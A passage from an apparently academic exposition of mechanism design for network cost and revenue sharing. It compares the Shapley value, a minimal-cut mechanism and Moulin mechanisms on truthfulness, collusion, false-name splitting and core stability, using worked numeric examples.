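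Strict incentives also make it more important to check for exaggerated reports. Suppose edge 1's true capacity is 1, and the organiser tests edges at random and pays nothing to an edge caught lying. To deter a report of 5, the organiser would need to test edge 1 at least 40% of the time under the minimal-cut mechanism, 14% under the Shapley value and 60% under the proportional rule.

An organiser could compromise by paying 99% of the Shapley value plus 1% of the minimal-cut payment. Like the small lottery, this adds a small but strict incentive to a truthful rule, but it needs no randomness and balances the budget exactly. An owner with capacity 3 would lose about 0.0008 by reporting 2. An owner with capacity 1 could never get more than about 0.59 by exaggerating.

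### Bridge edges

Even the minimal-cut mechanism isn't strict for a bridge edge. A bridge forms a cut by itself, so no minimal cut contains it along with other edges. Its owner therefore always gets the whole part assigned to that one cut, and that part rises only while the flow does.

Suppose edges 1 and 2, each with capacity 1, feed edge 3, which has capacity 5. The minimal cuts are {1, 2} and {3}, and the flow is 2. Owner 3 gets 1 for any report from 2 to 5, so it has no strict incentive to reveal its last three units, and its choice among these reports doesn't affect anyone else. Owners 1 and 2 do have strict incentives because they compete for shares of the same cut.

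An edge that is not a bridge can act as one when another owner reports zero capacity. If owner 2 in the four-edge network reports zero, owner 1 supplies all the capacity of the cut {1, 2} and its payoff is half the flow, which stops rising at a capacity of 2. Under the minimal-cut mechanism, every owner except the owner of a bridge has a strict incentive if all the others report positive capacities.

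### When there is nothing to share

No rule can be strict in every case if it balances the budget and never gives a truthful owner a negative payoff. Suppose owner i doesn't have a source-to-sink edge and all the others report zero. The flow is zero whatever owner i reports, so the payoffs must add up to zero. None of them can be negative, because every report is the truth for some possible capacity. Every payoff is therefore zero, whatever owner i reports.

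The same applies if only source-to-sink edges can carry flow, since stand-alone IR gives all the revenue to their owners. Any other owner can have strict incentives only when everyone else's reports allow some flow through the rest of the network.

One rule achieves strict incentives in all those cases, even for bridges. The organiser pays owners of source-to-sink edges their reported capacities, then divides the remaining revenue among the other owners in proportion to their reported capacities. If the others' reports allow a positive flow, at least one of the others included in this division has reported a positive capacity. Owner i's fraction therefore rises strictly with its own report, while the revenue being divided never falls. But this rule rewards useless capacity even more than the minimal-cut mechanism does. In the four-edge network, owner 1 could get almost all the revenue of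 2 by building a large enough edge.

An organiser with outside money could instead pay a small bonus for each unit of reported capacity, which would make truthful reporting strictly best even when everyone else reports zero. Without such a bonus, two owners whose unit edges run in series can both report zero in equilibrium, since neither can create any flow alone. Velez and Brown discuss a similar case, in which two people would like to swap houses but each asks to keep their own. They find that this equilibrium isn't plausible, because asking to swap is strictly better if there is any chance that the other person will ask too. Likewise, each owner does strictly better by reporting its full capacity if there is any chance that the other will.

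## Groups, splitting and merging

DSIC and IR protect against an agent who acts alone and under one name. But people who share a network often know each other, so neighbours can agree on what to report and several owners can leave together. A firm can also register one pipe as two.

### Two standards for joint lies

Suppose again that Ben values a slot on a shared line at 10 and Cora values it at 6, and the organiser sells it in a second-price auction. If both bid truthfully, Ben wins and pays 6. If Cora bids 0 as a favour to him, Ben pays nothing and she is no worse off. Schoppmann (2009), in *Collusion-Resistant Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, points out this weakness of an auction that is otherwise truthful. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the standard:

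- Under weak group strategyproofness, no group can lie in a way that makes every member strictly better off.
- Under strong group strategyproofness, no group can lie in a way that makes at least one member better off and no member worse off.

Both standards hold the outsiders' reports fixed. The auction meets the weak standard, because only one bidder can win and a losing accomplice gains nothing. It fails the strong standard, which is what most papers mean by "group-strategyproof". The strong standard assumes that members will misreport to help each other even when they gain nothing themselves, while the weak one assumes they won't. Neither standard covers payments between members of the group.

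### Joint lies about values

The marginal-cost mechanism fails even the weak standard. Suppose Alice and George both value water at 5,000. Connecting both yields a welfare of 1,000, and connecting either alone would yield no welfare gain, so each adds 1,000 to welfare and pays 4,000. If both claim 10,000, Alice pays only 2,000 and George 1,000, and the organiser's deficit rises from 1,000 to 6,000.

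They hardly need to coordinate. If Alice alone claims 10,000, her own charge stays at 4,000 and George's falls to 1,000. Moulin and Shenker show that when costs are submodular, a user who already gets service can exaggerate without changing their own charge, and that this never hurts anyone except the organiser.

Other joint lies require the users to trust each other more. In another of their examples, the costs are again 3 for one user, 5 for two and 6 for three, and the users' values are 4, 1.2 and 1.2. The efficient choice is to serve only the first user, who pays 3. If the other two both claim 4, all three are served and each pays 1. But if only one of them exaggerates, that user pays 1.8 for service they value at 1.2, while the other still gets service for 1.

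Moulin mechanisms with cross-monotonic shares meet the strong standard. Such a mechanism serves the largest acceptable group, meaning the largest one whose members all report at least their share. Let S be the group it serves when everyone is truthful, and S′ the group it serves after some users lie together. Suppose none of the liars ends up worse off.

Everyone in S′ then has a true value at least equal to their share in S′. The honest members accepted that share, and any liar with a lower value would have a negative payoff, which is worse than they got by telling the truth. So S′ is also acceptable at the true values and must lie inside S. By cross-monotonicity, the members of S′ pay at least as much as they would in S. Anyone left out of S′ has a payoff of zero, which is no better than under truthful reports, so nobody gains from the lie.

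In the example with values of 5,000, the Shapley shares are 5,000 for Alice and 4,000 for George. Both get water, and they cannot lower either charge by lying together.

Payments between users can defeat this protection. In the earlier case where Alice values water at 10,000 and George at 3,500, he refuses his share of 4,000 and she pays 8,000. Alice could give George 1,500 to claim that he values water at 4,000. He would then gain 1,000, and her gain would rise from 2,000 to 3,500. This collusion increases welfare because it gets the efficient pipe built, and the organiser still covers the cost.

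### Which cost shares resist groups

Shares that aren't cross-monotonic can also work when costs aren't submodular. In the earlier crowding example, serving either user alone costs 1 and serving both costs 4. Under cross-monotonic shares, neither user pays more when both are served than when served alone, so an organiser who never overcharges can collect at most 2 of the 4.

The organiser could instead offer service to user 1 at a price of 1, then offer it to user 2 for 3 if user 1 accepted and for 1 otherwise. This always covers the cost exactly, and neither user can gain by lying alone. If user 1's value is exactly 1, user 1 gains nothing by accepting but raises user 2's price from 1 to 3, so user 1 might refuse as a favour. The mechanism meets the strong standard if the organiser leaves user 1 out in this case. Otherwise, it meets only the weak one.

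Pountourakis and Vidali (2010), in *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing*, found exactly which shares can meet the strong standard for any cost function. They keep Moulin and Shenker's three basic conditions on charges and access. Suppose the organiser has to serve everyone in a group L and may also serve any other members of a larger group U. Call a user's lowest share, over all the served groups that these limits allow, the user's best price. The shares satisfy "Fence Monotonicity" if, for every choice of L and U:

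1. Some allowed group gives all its members their best prices at once.
2. For each optional user (in U but not in L), some allowed group includes that user and gives all its optional members their best prices.
3. If a group inside U that omits part of L would charge one of its members less than their best price, some of the omitted users could join it at their own best prices.

The third condition gives the property its name because the omitted users "fence" off the cheaper outcome by wanting service themselves. An equal split in the crowding example violates this condition. When L contains only user 1 and U contains both users, user 2 would pay 1 alone instead of 2, but user 1 would have to pay 2 to join, which is more than the best price of 1.

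The organiser must also serve a group that includes everyone who would strictly gain at their best price and leaves out users who can't afford theirs. It then settles ties so that everyone served pays their best price. Pountourakis and Vidali proved that a mechanism is strongly group-strategyproof exactly when it follows these rules with shares that satisfy Fence Monotonicity. They knew of no fast way to find the group in general.

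### How little of the cost such a mechanism may recover

Their characterisation also led to a negative result about budget balance. Suppose it costs 10 to serve any one of three users alone, 1 to serve user 1 with either of the others, 110 to serve users 2 and 3, and 1,110 to serve all three. For these costs, any strongly group-strategyproof mechanism that never collects more than the cost must sometimes collect a tenth of it or less.

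The proof uses three consequences of Fence Monotonicity. Two users can't both raise each other's shares. A user whose arrival lowers one member's share can't raise another member's. If user i's arrival lowers user j's share, j's presence can't raise i's share.

Suppose a mechanism did collect more than a tenth. Users 2 and 3 each pay at most 1 when served with user 1 only. They can't both raise each other's shares, so one of them, say user 2, still pays at most 1 when all three get service. There are then two cases:

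- If user 2 also pays at most 1 when served with user 3 only, user 3 has lowered user 2's share, which is more than 1 when user 2 is alone. User 2 therefore can't raise user 3's share above the 10 that user 3 pays at most when alone. The pair pays at most 11, which isn't more than a tenth of 110.
- If user 2 pays more than 1 in that pair, user 3 pays less than 109. User 1's arrival lowers user 2's share, so it can't raise user 3's, and user 2 can't raise user 1's share above 1. All three together pay less than 111, which is a tenth of 1,110.

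Replacing 10 with a larger number x, and the other costs with x² + x and x³ + x² + x, reduces the fraction to 1/x. The abstract of the journal version, *A Complete Characterization of Group‐Strategyproof Mechanisms of Cost‐Sharing* (2012), calls this "arbitrarily poor budget balance".

These costs don't look much like those of a water network. Serving user 2 alone costs ten times as much as serving users 1 and 2 together, but an organiser with pipes could build the cheaper connection and leave user 1's tap closed. The example shows what can go wrong with arbitrary costs, and organisers with submodular costs can still use the Shapley shares. Some practical problems have costs that fall between these two cases. Schoppmann reports that for several natural ones, every Moulin mechanism has poor budget balance and efficiency, and develops other techniques for them.

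### Joint lies about capacity

When revenue is shared by the Shapley value, owners can gain by lying together. Suppose unit edges 1 and 2 both feed unit edge 3. Owners 1 and 2 each get 1/6 if they report truthfully. If both report a capacity of 1/2, the flow is still 1, but the organiser now needs both edges to fill edge 3. Owners 1 and 2 then get 1/4 each, and owner 3's payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Both liars strictly gain, so the Shapley mechanism fails even the weak standard, although neither owner could gain by lying alone.

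The minimal-cut mechanism pays owners 1 and 2 a quarter each in both cases. In fact, it resists joint understatement on every network. Apart from payments for source-to-sink edges, a group T gets a total of

(F/m) × Σ ĉ(T ∩ M)/ĉ(M),

where the sum runs over all m minimal cuts M. If members report less, the flow F can't rise, and neither can the fraction of any cut's capacity that the group holds. The owners of source-to-sink edges lose whatever they hide. The group's total therefore never rises, so one member can gain only if another loses. Payments between members can't help either, because there is nothing extra to share.

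### One owner with several names

Suppose the organiser can't tell who is behind each name. Huang and colleagues call a mechanism split-proof if no owner gains by dividing an edge into two parallel edges with the same total capacity, held under different names. It is merge-proof if the owners of two parallel edges don't gain in total by combining them into one.

The Shapley value has neither property. Suppose five parallel edges feed a single unit edge, and one of the five has capacity 2 while the others have capacity 1. The owner of the capacity-2 edge adds value only by arriving second, right after the owner of the single edge, which happens with probability 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30. If the owner splits the capacity-2 edge into two unit edges under separate names, there are seven names in the ordering, and each half gets 1/7 × 1/6 = 1/42. The owner's total share rises from 1/30 to 2/42.

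With fewer rivals, merging pays instead. Two parallel unit edges that feed a third get 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total. If their owners merge them into one edge of capacity 2, they get 1/2. The general pattern is easy to see: an owner with k unit edges and r rivals in front of the single edge gets

k/[(r + k)(r + k + 1)].

A second name lowers this amount if there are no rivals, leaves it unchanged if there is one rival, and raises it if there are two or more. Each extra name gives the owner another chance to arrive at the right moment but reduces the value of the owner's other names.

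Under the minimal-cut mechanism, owners receive the same total whether an edge is reported under one name or several. A minimal cut that contains one of two parallel edges must contain the other, because otherwise a route would stay open. Splitting an edge or merging parallel edges therefore doesn't change the number of cuts, the capacity of any cut or the flow. Together, the two halves hold the same fraction of each cut as the whole edge did. Owners of source-to-sink edges receive their reported capacity, so their total doesn't change either.

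However, these tests cover only parallel parts. An owner could also install a valve halfway along a pipe and register the two halves as consecutive edges. If two unit edges run in series, each owner gets 1/2 under either mechanism. If one owner splits an edge this way, each of the three edges gets 1/3, so that owner's share rises to 2/3. The organiser could refuse to count the valve as a new node, but it would first have to know that both halves have the same owner.

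Studies of other cooperative games have found the same problem. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) finds that one of n players can increase its Shapley share by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1) by dividing its votes between two names. The increase is largest when a decision needs everyone's votes, just as a flow needs every edge in a series. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), on paying people for data, proves that no rule can both pay exact Shapley shares to the registered names and resist splitting in every monotone game. This is true even if every group's value is 0 or 1.

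False names can also help users who share a cost. In the earlier example of a water main that costs 1,000, four households value it at 999, 499, 333 and 249, and under Shapley shares none of them gets water. If the first household registers twice, each of the five names is offered a share of 200, and everyone accepts. The first household pays 400 and gains 599. The others gain too, because the first household pays a larger share of the cost.

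### When another owner's capacity grows

Owners may also worry about losing out when someone else invests. Huang and colleagues require that no owner's payoff should fall when another owner reports more capacity and the flow rises as a result. They call this cross monotonicity, but it concerns capacities, not the number of users.

The Shapley value fails this test on the four-edge network with capacities (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). Owner 2 adds 0.5 to every group that includes owner 3 or 4, and its payoff is 1/3. If edge 1's capacity rises to 0.6, the total flow rises from 1 to 1.1. But owner 2 now adds only 0.4 to the groups {1, 3} and {1, 4}, because edge 1 leaves less room on the group's only downstream edge. Each of these groups has a weight of 1/12, so owner 2's payoff falls by 0.2/12 = 1/60, to 19/60.

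Edges 1 and 2 are substitutes, meaning that more capacity on one never makes the other more useful. Huang and colleagues proved that if two edges are substitutes whatever the other capacities are, adding capacity to one never raises the Shapley payoff of the other's owner. If the two edges are always complements, as edges in series are, adding capacity to one never lowers that payoff.

Under the minimal-cut mechanism, an owner never loses as long as all of the other's extra capacity adds to the flow. If x extra units raise the flow by x, the amount paid per unit of capacity in a cut that contains the larger edge changes in proportion from

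F/ĉ(M) to (F + x)/(ĉ(M) + x).

This can't be a decrease, because the flow F never exceeds the cut's capacity. In cuts without the larger edge, there is more money to divide. In the example, owner 2 gets 1/4 both before and after the increase, while owners 3 and 4 gain.

The guarantee needs the condition about useful capacity. Suppose the capacities are (0.9, 1, 1, 1) and edge 1 grows to 2. The flow rises from 1.9 to 2, but most of the new capacity is useless, and owner 2's payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The guarantee therefore holds only until edge 1 stops limiting the flow.

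The table compares the two mechanisms in the examples so far.

| Change | Payoff | Shapley value | Minimal-cut mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel owners both report half their capacity | Their total | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
| An owner with four rivals splits an edge of capacity 2 | That owner's total | 1/30 → 2/42 | 1/6 → 1/6 |
| Two parallel owners merge | Their total | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
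| Edge 1 grows from 0.5 to 0.6 | Owner 2's payoff | 1/3 → 19/60 | 1/4 → 1/4 |

Huang and colleagues show that one core rule, which pays the owners of the minimum cut nearest the source, is both split-proof and merge-proof. But no core rule passes the investment test. If edge 1 of the four-edge network has no capacity and the others have capacity 1, the core gives the whole revenue of 1 to owner 2. When edge 1 grows to capacity 1, the flow doubles. If owner 2 still gets 1, owner 1 must also get 1, which leaves nothing for owners 3 and 4. But the same argument with edge 3 growing instead would require owner 4 to get 1.

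### Groups that could leave

A group may also do better by leaving the mechanism. This isn't a problem for Moulin mechanisms that balance the budget. If S is any part of the group that gets service, cross-monotonicity means that its members pay no more than they would if the organiser served only S. They would then pay C(S) in total, so they can't save money by building their own network.

When owners share revenue, by contrast, no truthful rule can always produce a core division. In the four-edge network with capacities (2, 1, 1, 1), owners 1, 3 and 4 could earn 2 without owner 2, but the Shapley value gives them a total of only 7/4 and the minimal-cut mechanism gives them 5/3. The difference goes to owner 2, whose edge is unnecessary for the flow.

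The minimal-cut mechanism can pay much more than the Shapley value for unnecessary edges. If nine parallel unit edges feed one unit edge, the owner of any one of the nine and the owner of the single edge could earn 1 together. The pair gets about 0.91 under the Shapley value but only 0.56 under the minimal-cut mechanism, which always gives half the revenue to the nine parallel edges.

A group that could earn more by leaving still has to agree on how to divide the money. If owners 1, 3 and 4 left the four-edge network and used the Shapley value among themselves, owner 1 would get 1, but owners 3 and 4 would get only 1/2 each, less than the 7/12 each had before. Under the minimal-cut mechanism, owners 3 and 4 would get 1/2 each whether they left or stayed. Owner 1 would therefore have to offer them a different division, and the three would again have to decide how to keep their reports truthful.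 This makes leaving harder, but they still have an incentive to leave because they would have more money to divide.

### When the Shapley value is stable

In a convex game, where an owner never adds less to a group after others have joined it, no group can gain by leaving if the organiser pays Shapley values. An owner's Shapley value is the average, over all orders of arrival, of what it adds to the owners ahead of it. In any order, each member of a group S adds at least as much as it would if only the members of S ahead of it had arrived. These second amounts add up to v(S), so the members of S together add at least v(S) in every order, and therefore on average.

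Xiao and colleagues' condition for convex flow games is that all paths can run full at once. They proved that, if every edge lies on some path, this condition is equivalent to having a minimum cut made up entirely of private edges. They also showed that paths in a convex flow game can't branch again after merging, unlike those in the four-edge network, which branch again at the middle node.

In a convex flow game, each path contributes its own capacity c(P) to the revenue, independently of the others. The Shapley value divides that amount equally among the |P| owners along the path, so the owner of edge e gets

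Σ c(P)/|P|,

where the sum runs over the paths that contain e. If an owner leaves, the others lose their shares of the paths that ran through its edge and keep everything else. Nobody therefore has a reason to want anyone excluded.

On separate routes, truthfulness and the core don't conflict, and under the Shapley mechanism owners also can't gain by understating their capacities together. Doing so can only reduce a route's capacity, and extra capacity on one edge never hurts another owner. Splitting an edge into parallel halves doesn't help either. The owner of an edge of capacity 2 in series with a unit edge would get 1/3 after splitting it, instead of 1/2. An owner can still gain by registering an edge as two consecutive halves, because the organiser divides the route's capacity equally among its edges.

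Where routes share an edge, the Shapley value can be stable at capacities well below those that make the game convex. Suppose unit edges 1 and 2 feed edge 3, whose capacity d is between 1 and 2. Owners 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 1/6 + (d − 1)/3. Owner 3 and either of the others could earn 1 as a pair, and their Shapley values add up to at least 1 exactly when d is at least 1.25. The game is convex only when d reaches 2, so an organiser who required convexity would reject many networks on which the Shapley value is stable.
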